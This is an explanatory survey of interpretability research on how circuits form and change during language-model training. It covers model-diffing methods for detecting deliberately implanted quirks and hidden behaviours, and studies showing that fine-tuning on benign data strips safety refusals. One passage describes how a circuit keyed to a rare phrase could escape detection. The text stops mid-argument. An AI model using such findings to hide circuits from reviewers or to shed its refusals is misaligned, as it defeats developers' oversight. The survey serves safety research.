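A neural network forms circuits during training that nobody has listed, unlike the features of a telephone network or a car, so researchers have to work out afterwards which parts do what. Some developers make this easier by publishing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can compare these to see when a circuit appears and whether it later changes. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of small language models with 154 checkpoints each.

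A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and neurons. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and neurons process the information at each token separately.

### Finding a circuit by intervention

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models match a verb to its subject. After "The key to the cabinet", a model should give "is" a higher probability than "are". After "The keys to the cabinet", it should do the reverse. For many such pairs, call one sentence the original and the other its counterpart, and let

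G = average of log [ p(original's verb) / p(counterpart's verb) ]

At the end of training, the model pythia-1b had G = 3.48 on the originals, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. On the counterparts G was −3.48.

To test whether some parts are necessary, the researchers replace those parts' activations with an average over many sentences, which removes the information they carry about the current subject. To test whether the parts are sufficient, the researchers keep the original sentence but give the parts the activations they would have on the counterpart sentence.

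necessity = (G_original − G_averaged) / G_original

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_counterpart)

One candidate circuit had 18 neurons and one attention head. Averaging its activations lowered G to 0.76, and swapping them lowered it to −2.29.

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

After the swap, the model reads "The key to the cabinet" and favours "are".

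Removing a part can be misleading on its own, because some parts are necessary for almost everything. When Yao and colleagues averaged out the first layer's neurons at the subject, the damage was so general that they left that layer out of the analysis. Removal can also miss a part that has a backup. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) tested fully trained Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights on a copying task. Removing any single head left accuracy unchanged at 0.95, which Dong attributes to interchangeable copies of the circuit.

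### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

The best-known circuit in language models continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If token A was followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit makes B more likely. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of "sat" now carries the information "preceded by cat".
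2. In a later layer, an induction head works at the second "cat". It finds the earlier position marked "preceded by cat", which is the position of "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the output and raises its probability as the next token.

The induction head needs the marks that the previous-token head leaves, and those marks don't lead to this prediction without the induction head. The two heads must be in different layers, so a one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit this way. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

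Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training. At the same time, models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the training loss (a measure of prediction error) showed a bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement occurred at that point too. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the improvement. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

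In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models of about a billion active weights through training and compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

| Model | Three induction heads present | Half of all heads are sinks | How sinks spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion | Gradually |
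| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | Sharply |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 419 billion | Gradually |

In OLMo and OLMoE, induction heads appeared at least ten times earlier in training than widespread sinks, so these are separate transitions. In Pythia, induction heads and the first sinks appeared between the same two checkpoints, and Xu could not tell which came first.

In Xu's study, the share of sinks in OLMo jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. Xu also had only one training run of each model.

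The 2022 finding concerned induction heads, not sinks, so none of this contradicts it. Xu's checkpoints are too far apart to test whether induction heads formed abruptly. Pythia's strongest induction head was still weak at 1.1 billion tokens and fully formed at the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion tokens.

### Stable grammar, changing parts

Yao and colleagues tested whether a circuit, once formed, stays the same for as long as the behaviour does. They studied verb agreement in pythia-1b and in ten separately trained runs of the smaller pythia-410m. They counted a model as correct on a pair of sentences only if it favoured the right verb in both.

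Up to step 512 of 143,000, every model got less than 2 per cent of the pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, pythia-1b got 99.0 per cent right. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 94.8 per cent, although the gaps between the right and wrong verbs had grown slightly. The median for the ten smaller runs fell from 96.9 to 91.7 per cent over the same period. In pythia-1b, the final errors came from sentences where another noun differed in number from the subject, as in "the key to the cabinets".

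Much more changed inside pythia-1b. The table shows roughly how many neurons at the subject it took to reach at least 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. It also gives scores for two attention heads that carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the point where the model predicts the verb. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15.

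| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15 H7 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the fall in the number of neurons happened by step 18,000, and the count then rose a little. Of the 21 neurons needed at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. The main change was in where their information went. To trace this, the researchers swapped a neuron's activation, then repeated the swap while preventing one head from passing on the effect. If the effect disappeared, it had travelled through that head. During training, neurons that had fed L15 H7 came to feed L13 H7 instead.

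The final circuit of 18 neurons and one head also worked on sentences unlike those used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, it was 73 per cent necessary and 82 per cent sufficient, but it failed on sentences with an adverb just before the verb. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand. They don't present the circuit as complete, because another head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal.

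The smaller models changed too. In all ten runs, the top three heads at the end of training differed from those at step 2,000, and the leading head changed in six. In one run, the loss briefly spiked at about step 83,000. Before the spike, 12 subject neurons were enough for agreement. By the end, the model needed 30, none of them among the original 12, though it handled agreement no worse than before.

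Stable behaviour therefore doesn't show that the mechanism behind it is stable. Suppose an engineer at step 2,000 had built a monitor that read the subject's number from L15 H7. By the end of training, that head had little influence on the verb. The engineer would not have discovered this by rerunning the grammar test, because the model still passed it.

These results cover one English grammatical rule over nearly all of a model's initial training. A short model update may change the circuits much less. Yao and colleagues say they cannot explain why the circuits shrink or why their heads change.

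Xu found similar turnover among induction heads. Of the heads that were in either the circuit that first formed or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. In OLMo the overlap was low because heads joined later, but in Pythia and OLMoE some strong early heads also stopped doing induction.

Whether these heads still mattered depended on how they changed afterwards. In Pythia they became attention sinks, and removing them at the end did no harm. One OLMoE head had instead begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, which is a step in finding which token followed it last time. It no longer looked like an induction head, but removing it still lowered the score by 3.1 percentage points on a test where the intact model scored only 4 or 5 per cent. Someone who identified the circuit only by what its heads attend to would have left this head out.

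### Can the algorithm stay the same?

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives a more reassuring account of how circuits change. The study followed circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In one task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads lower the probability of the repeated name, and others copy the correct name to the output.

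Tigges and colleagues found that the attention heads doing these jobs changed during training but the overall algorithm did not. They conclude that a circuit analysis can still be informative after the model is trained further, even though the circuit's parts can shift substantially late in training. They did not study fine-tuning.

This fits the agreement results if we describe the algorithm broadly, as detecting the subject's number, carrying it forward and choosing the verb, but the details did change. L15 H7 read the number almost entirely from the subject, but by the end L13 H7 also took a substantial part of it from the preposition. Whether an earlier analysis still holds therefore depends on how detailed it was. For example, a claim that the model uses the subject's number would still hold, but a claim about which head carries it would not.

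The algorithm also has to form first, and its parts may form at different times. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked at the John and Mary task very early in training. At step 2,000, a Pythia model with 160 million weights chose the right one of the two names only 31.7 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Nine further runs of the same model also fell below chance.

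Heads that copied the repeated name had formed by then, but the head that would later suppress it was barely working. Replacing the copying heads' outputs with averages moved the preference towards the correct name. In three sizes of Pythia, transplanting the suppressing head's final weights into the early model produced between 35 and 68 per cent of the improvement that full training eventually brought.

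The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, so someone watching only the loss would have missed that the model was getting worse at this task. Examining the finished circuit would not reveal the decline either, because by then the copying and suppression are in balance.

### New circuits or stronger old ones?

A map of the original model's circuits remains useful if further training strengthens those circuits, but it may not include new ones that form. The number of attention heads and neurons usually stays fixed, so a "new" circuit consists of existing parts that have begun to work together on something they did not do before.

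Two papers from 2024 support the view that training can strengthen existing components. One of them, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* by Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. Fine-tuned versions did this better but used mostly the same circuit, and most of the gain came from handling information about position more effectively.

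In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning models trained on artificial tasks rarely changed their underlying capabilities. It usually added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. A capability that seemed lost could return after a few steps of further training. If a model's refusals are such a wrapper, a little further training might undo them too.

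Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, changed only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights. That fits the view that training strengthens existing components but doesn't establish it, since a small set of changes could also connect old parts in a new way.

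In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared reasoning circuits before and after training and reported that some attention heads had taken on new roles. Training on worked examples steadily added such heads. Reinforcement learning added fewer, and some dropped out again as the reward fluctuated.

Converting a model to a different way of generating text is a more drastic change. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that originally generated text from left to right. Developers had trained them further to fill in masked words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. For each task, Kong and colleagues compared the 1,000 most influential connections in the old version with the 1,000 most influential in the new one.

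On the John and Mary task, a Qwen model and its converted version, Dream, shared about 324 of their 1,000 connections. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1 per cent, while removing the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4 per cent. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the two versions shared only about 16 connections. The average position of the influential parts also moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8.

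Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps old circuits for tasks the model can solve from earlier text and reorganises them for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The shift to earlier layers supports this conclusion better than the shared connections do. Qwen and Dream shared more connections when filling in missing phrases, which needs the whole sequence, than on the John and Mary task. A converted LLaMA model shared only about 162 connections with its original on the John and Mary task, which is weak evidence that it kept the old circuit.

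The comparison also used only problems that both versions solved. On Countdown, these were about a fifth of the puzzles. Dream solved 47.7 per cent overall and Qwen 23.6 per cent. The comparison therefore shows that Dream reached the same answers in a different way, but not how it solved the puzzles that Qwen could not.

Together, these studies suggest that light fine-tuning mostly reuses circuits, and that a model reorganises more when its new task needs a different kind of computation. They cover too few kinds of training to show when a model shifts from mostly reusing circuits to reorganising them. A developer therefore cannot assume that an update has only strengthened existing circuits.

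### A proposed law for when circuits form

If some circuits need several parts to work at all, it would help to know how long training takes to assemble them. Dong proposes a formula for the rate J at which such a circuit forms:

J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

K is the number of missing parts that must form together. N is the number of places where the circuit could form, ν is the frequency of attempts during training, and σ(c) depends on c, the share of the data that is relevant. D is the rate at which training destroys partly formed circuits, and β sets the penalty for each missing part.

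The expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of missing parts because their probabilities multiply. Suppose each part has a one in ten chance of being in place at any attempt, independently of the others. Two missing parts are both in place once in 100 attempts on average, and three are in place once in 1,000. Having only two of the three brings no benefit, so training doesn't reinforce them until the third is also in place.

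On an artificial task with no shortcuts, Dong found that a five-part circuit with three parts missing took about as long to form as a three-part circuit starting from nothing. This supports the idea that the time depends on the missing parts rather than the circuit's total size. Other artificial tasks turned out to have a shortcut that needed only two parts, and Dong withdrew the measurements affected by it.

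The support is weaker in real language models. Removing one part of a circuit left a median of 17 per cent of the capability, whereas removing a random head left all of it. But Dong counted a head as a part only if removing it alone destroyed the capability, so the large loss was partly a result of how the parts were chosen. The test also used finished circuits, whose parts may have formed one at a time. Dong accepts that parts that are useful by themselves form earlier, and applies the law only to the final joint step.

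Dong estimates that β is about 0.23 for real models, so each extra missing part makes the wait only about 1.26 times as long. The direct measurements cover two to four parts, and a straight line fits them slightly better than the exponential does.

One forecast based on the law has succeeded. In five Pythia models, the induction circuit took about 1.24 times as long to form as its previous-token head. Dong used this ratio to predict when the circuit would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5 per cent. Five of the six were Pythia models trained on a version of the same data with duplicates removed, so they were fairly similar to the first group.

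The unproved premise, which Dong calls "mixing", is that before a circuit forms, the random variation in training moves the network around its possible states thoroughly enough for the mathematics of rare events to apply. As mixing predicts, in the artificial tasks that were hardest to learn, the circuit was no more likely to form soon after a long wait than after a short one. This result doesn't prove mixing, and nobody has proved it for transformers. The largest models in Dong's experiments had 1.4 billion weights.

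Dong continued training a Pythia model with 70 million weights on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. The induction circuit formed in none of the 12 runs in which repeated passages made up 26 per cent or less of the data, but it formed in four of five runs at 28 per cent. At 50 per cent it appeared after about 470 steps. Whether or not the law is right, a model that lacks a capability when tested could still develop it quickly during a later update with a different mix of data.

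## Can new components inside a trained network be found?

If an update can give a model a circuit that it lacked when developers tested it, they need a way to find the new circuit. Elhage and colleagues described the most ambitious version of this idea in 2022. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and they thought that listing all its learned features would be a significant step. The aim is a statement of this form:

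for every learned feature x in the network, x does not do H

H stands for something harmful. A complete list would also help with dangers nobody had thought of, because it would cover everything in the network.

Elhage and colleagues add that H needs careful wording. A model that understands the world needs some way to represent lying, if only to recognise a liar in a story. So the useful claim is that no learned feature for deception takes part in certain circuits, such as those that determine the model's own answers.

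The claim covers every learned feature, so a single exception makes it false. If researchers have examined 999 of a network's 1,000 learned features, the last one may still do H. Even if they examine all 1,000, later fine-tuning may add another that does H.

### Three learned features in two dimensions

Listing learned features would be easy if each neuron stood for one thing. The overlap between learned features, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition, prevents this. For example, a layer with two neurons can hold three learned features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

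a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads the strength of a by multiplying the activations by a, number by number, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. It reads b and c the same way. If only a is active, with strength 1, the totals for a, b and c are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a and b are both active with strength 1, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network reads a and b at half their true strength. The arrangement therefore works well only if the learned features are rarely active together.

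Suppose a researcher has found directions a and b but not c, which equals −a − b. Any point in the plane is a combination of a and b, so the researcher can describe every activation without c and has no sign that the list is incomplete. Removing a and searching what is left does not help, because b and c then point in opposite directions along one line and look like a single learned feature that can be positive or negative.

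### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder deals with this by combining only a few directions at a time, and only in positive amounts. It is a small separate network that rebuilds the model's activations for each token by adding up directions from a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than there are neurons. Since −a − b uses negative amounts, the autoencoder needs a third entry to rebuild c accurately. Researchers then read the text that activates each entry most strongly to work out what the entry represents.

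To find what an update has changed, a researcher can train one dictionary on both the old model and the new one, a method Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They compare model diffing to software review, in which programmers read only what has changed since the last version. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that if a separate autoencoder is trained on each model, the two dictionaries cannot be compared directly, because nothing links an entry in one to an entry in the other.

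A crosscoder for two models works as follows.

1. Both models read the same text, and the researcher records their activations at the same layer.
2. An encoder turns the two sets of activations into one list of amounts, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, most of which are zero.
3. Each entry j has two directions, one for each model. The decoder uses the same amounts to rebuild both sets of activations:

   old activations ≈ Σ fⱼ oldⱼ

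   new activations ≈ Σ fⱼ newⱼ

4. After training, the researcher compares the lengths of each entry's two directions. If oldⱼ has length zero, entry j does nothing to rebuild the old model, which suggests that its learned feature exists only in the new one.

A score from 0 to 1 expresses the comparison:

score = ½ × (1 + (length of newⱼ − length of oldⱼ) / the greater of the two)

The score is 0.5 when the old and new directions have equal length, 0.75 when the old one is half as long as the new one, and 1 when the old one has length zero.

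Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The entries fell into three clear groups: shared, only in the base model, and only in the fine-tuned model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 entries of its own, most of them hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such entries tend to be active often and to mix several meanings.

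In a few thousand of the shared entries, the two directions were almost unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. A safety reviewer who read only the entries exclusive to the fine-tuned model would miss these changes.

### Entries that only look new

Training for the original crosscoder penalizes each active entry by its amount times the combined length of its two directions, to keep most amounts at zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways this penalty can make a shared learned feature look new.

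The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a learned feature is strong in the new model but has a strength of only 0.1 in the old one, and training adds a penalty of 0.3 per unit of a direction's length. An old direction of length 0.1 would remove a squared error of 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.03. Shorter directions also add more penalty than they remove error, so training shrinks the length to zero, and the feature seems absent from the old model.

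In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses one entry for a learned feature in the new model and different entries for the same feature in the old model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is 2 for one shared entry with two directions, each of length 1, and also 2 for two exclusive entries with one such direction each.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights, before and after its developers trained it for chat. The original crosscoder marked 3,176 entries as exclusive to the chat model. The researchers then rescaled each entry's direction to fit the old model's activations and measured how well it explained them. They found that most of the entries were also present in the old model.

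Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of text. Most of the entries that this version marked as exclusive passed the same test, including entries for requests for harmful instructions and for false statements by the user. Researchers have continued to use BatchTopK, for example in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

The repaired crosscoder still misses much of the difference between the old model and the chat model. Minder and colleagues added the crosscoder's entries to the old model's activations and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Adding all the entries closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole responses. Transplanting only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild closed slightly more. The missing part therefore accounted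 for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the entries did.

Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different text. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead start with a dictionary for the old model and fine-tune it to see how the entries change.

### Looking for the change itself

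Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may change activations only slightly and on few tokens, so an ordinary crosscoder gains little by using entries to represent the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the training objective:

‖(new activations − old activations) − Σ fⱼ (newⱼ − oldⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved entries, so the shared ones cannot account for the change. The training text also includes the two models' own responses, because fine-tuning affects these most.

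Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models that researchers had deliberately given a known quirk. Two had learned false facts, for example that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. One hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The other six had been trained on harmful advice and now behaved badly more generally.

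For each model, the team took the three entries that looked most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted the method as successful if adding or subtracting an entry's direction changed the relevant behaviour and the text that activated the entry fitted the quirk. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier method that sets aside entries for shared learned features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one version).

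The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but that rate counts models on which a method found nothing, and those are misses. False alarms did occur, since for most models only the top-ranked of the three entries had any effect. The team also compared two identical copies of a model, and every reserved entry correctly came out as shared. That test is easy because identical copies have identical activations. A fairer test would use a model fine-tuned on harmless text.

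Fine-tuning may have activated something already in the original model rather than created something new. When the team added the cake entry's direction to the original model, that model also endorsed the false claim about the oven, so it could already respond to the direction before fine-tuning.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compare what the two models compute instead of their activations. A transcoder adapter is a research tool, unlike the adapters that developers attach to change a model's behaviour. At each layer it learns a correction T:

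new neurons' output ≈ old neurons' output + T

T has its own dictionary, with only a few entries active at a time. It represents only the difference, so every entry corresponds to some change and comparing lengths is unnecessary.

The team's main example was a Qwen mathematics model with seven billion weights and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. The two disagreed about the most likely next token 39.2 per cent of the time. Putting the old neurons into the reasoning model and leaving the rest unchanged gave 28.5 per cent disagreement. Adding the correction reduced this to between 13.6 and 9.2 per cent, depending on how many entries could be active. Directly retraining all the neurons gave 8.5 per cent.

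The correction had about 229,000 entries. An automatic classifier labelled 48 per cent of them as ordinary language entries of the kind found in any model, 37 per cent as concerning technical subjects, and only 9 per cent as concerning reasoning. A reviewer looking for one dangerous change would have to search all of them.

The search is easier when the behaviour to look for is known. For example, reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider. Hu and colleagues traced this habit to about 5,600 entries, or 2.5 per cent. Removing them cut the word's frequency from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy did not fall on three of four tests, but on the fourth it fell from 26 to 20 per cent.

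The correction covers neurons but not attention heads, so it would not show an induction circuit. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that an entry may represent a superficial change to an old computation, such as a slight rescaling of its output.

### Traces of narrow training

A much simpler method also works on models with deliberate quirks. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, it answered a request for a joke about a barista with advice on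 high-growth stocks.

The team gave these results to an AI investigator, which also had five chances to question both models. It identified at least the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 test models. An investigator that could only question the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The test models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights.

The researchers suspect overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they gave the fine-tuned model the old model's activations along the difference between the two. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse for all three models they tried. It improved predictions on ordinary text for two of them, as expected if the model had overfitted. The third was hard to judge because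 its activations had changed so much overall.

Ordinary training uses varied data, so the researchers doubt that it leaves such clear traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad training for chat left few traces or none.

This also weakens the evidence for Delta-Crosscoder. Its ten test models came from the same four kinds of narrow training, so its perfect score may be partly due to the strong traces such training leaves in a model. A developer who fine-tunes on a broad mixture of data has little reason to expect the same success.

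### What a proof about a circuit covers

None of these methods proves anything about a network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do prove something about circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit only on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues prove that for every input z in a region Z,

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ

G(z) is the output of the whole network, C(z) is the output of the circuit with the rest of the network held fixed, and δ is the permitted difference. Z contains the infinitely many slight variations of a few sample images. To check them all, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. A program for verifying neural networks then proves that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. A second kind of proof lets the parts outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs from Z.

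The table shows how often circuits found by the usual sampling method matched the network throughout the region. Circuits found by the new method were all proven to match it there. The components are single neurons for the handwritten digits and filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places) for the other tasks.

| Task | Components in the network | Sampled circuits that matched throughout | Average time to find a proved circuit |
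|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The low success rates for sampling give reason to doubt circuits that researchers have identified only by testing examples. But these networks are tiny, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

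The proof also does not rule out other circuits in the same network. In one of the paper's examples, a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components. One component outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output 1 if the bits differ, and one always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. The matching pairs cancel out, so the result is always x₂.

The first component alone gives the network's answer, x₂, so it is a faithful circuit. But x₂ can also be computed by combining a component that outputs x₁ with one that outputs whether the two bits differ. A proof about either circuit does not show that the other exists. Similarly, an update could add two components that cancel out on every input in the region, and the proof would still hold, even though the components might not cancel outside the region.

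### Can learned features be counted?

Some researchers doubt that a network consists of a definite number of learned features. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature and offered three possible definitions.

Suppose a model keeps track of the day and the hour in a story. A dictionary could represent this with 7 entries for days and 24 for hours, 31 in all, or with one entry for each of the 168 hours in a week. A larger dictionary may use the longer list, or in the extreme case have an entry for every example in its training data, even though the model hasn't changed. An entry for "Tuesday at three" might therefore appear after an update that added no such component to the model.

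Some of a network's knowledge may not be represented by any single feature. An adding machine gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, but no part of it represents the rule that order does not matter. The rule follows from how the whole machine works. If a network's tendency to deceive were like this, a complete list of its learned features might not include it.

One reply is to use better dictionaries. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) groups dictionary entries into blocks, so that one block can represent something with several dimensions. On artificial data whose structures were known, the method recovered 77 per cent of them well, and an improved rule for choosing blocks raised this to 90 per cent. However, a crosscoder built from blocks often put something found only in one model into the same block as something found only in the other, which makes it less useful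 for finding what an update has added.

Another reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being the one correct list. Hu and colleagues could remove most of the hesitation from a model whether or not their 5,600 entries were its true parts. Their method may also capture a change in a rule that no single part represents, because it models the change in what the neurons compute. This is a good defence of using dictionaries to find things, but the claim about "every learned feature" requires a definite list. A known problem with sparse autoencoders is that their entries vary between training runs, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). If two runs on the same network produce different lists, at least one list is incomplete or incorrect.

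### Can any method certify that nothing new has appeared?

No existing method can find new components in a large language model after an update. A developer can check whether the weights are identical to the earlier version's, but this doesn't help after an update, which changes them. For a very small network, a proof can establish limits on the outputs for a chosen range of inputs, but it doesn't show that no new components have formed.

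Better dictionaries would not be enough, because a dictionary can include only what is active in the text used to train it. Suppose fine-tuning has added a circuit that responds only to a phrase found about once in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, and a sample of that size has about a 2 per cent chance of containing the phrase. Without the phrase, the method would have no example of the circuit being active, and the developer would see the same result as if the circuit did not exist.

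## What happens to safety behaviour when a model is trained further?

Developers cannot list the circuits that an update adds to a large model, but they can run the same safety test before and after it. If the result gets worse, the update may be faulty in itself, or it may do harm only in combination with something already in the model. The model may also be as safe as before, but the old evidence no longer shows it. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a test score alone, so they add controls or look inside the model.

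### Harmless data, fewer refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ordinary training data can weaken a model's refusals. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows how many responses received the worst rating before and after one training pass through each dataset. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images.

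| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Mixing refusals of harmful requests into the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7 per cent with 500 such examples added to Alpaca and 22.1 per cent with 1,000.

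This looks like a failure in combination. The datasets did not teach the models how to write malware, so they must already have known how, and the training made them more willing to use that knowledge. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models had forgotten their safety training, or that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, but they measured only behaviour and could not tell which explanation was right.

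According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), training LoRA adapters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also substantially weakened the safety behaviour of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. This is another failure in combination, and the comparison shows only that the models' behaviour changed.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger effect with far less data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra refusal training until neither gave an unsafe answer on Qi and colleagues' benchmark. After they then trained the models on 100 Alpaca examples, between 59.6 and 85.7 per cent of answers on the benchmark were unsafe, depending on the model and how much refusal training it had received.

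The training was unusually harsh, which probably explains part of the difference. Guo and colleagues went through the data five times, with a learning rate 2.5 times that of Qi and colleagues and much smaller batches. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally do more damage. In the worst case, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 66 to 52 per cent. After 5,000 examples it was 31 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

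LoRA adapters did less harm. After 100 examples, the Llama model that had gone from 0 to 85.7 per cent reached only 24.5 per cent with an adapter, and the corresponding Qwen model stayed at 0.1 per cent. After 5,000 examples, however, the Llama model reached 58.8 per cent and the Qwen model reached 21.2 per cent.

One explanation is that a few examples happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful data would. To test this, Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples least like harmful data in their effect on the weights. The rate still rose to 54.2 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for random examples. Removing suspicious examples would therefore have reduced the damage but not prevented it.

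### Are the refusals gone or overridden?

Guo and colleagues also measured, after each layer, how strongly the models' activations favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a helpful answer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that the old component survived and something else outweighed it.

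They place the change in the last layers, but their two main pieces of evidence for this are weaker than they look.

- They copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. This restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. But the final activation almost completely determines the next word, so the copy would have restored most of the preference wherever the damage was.
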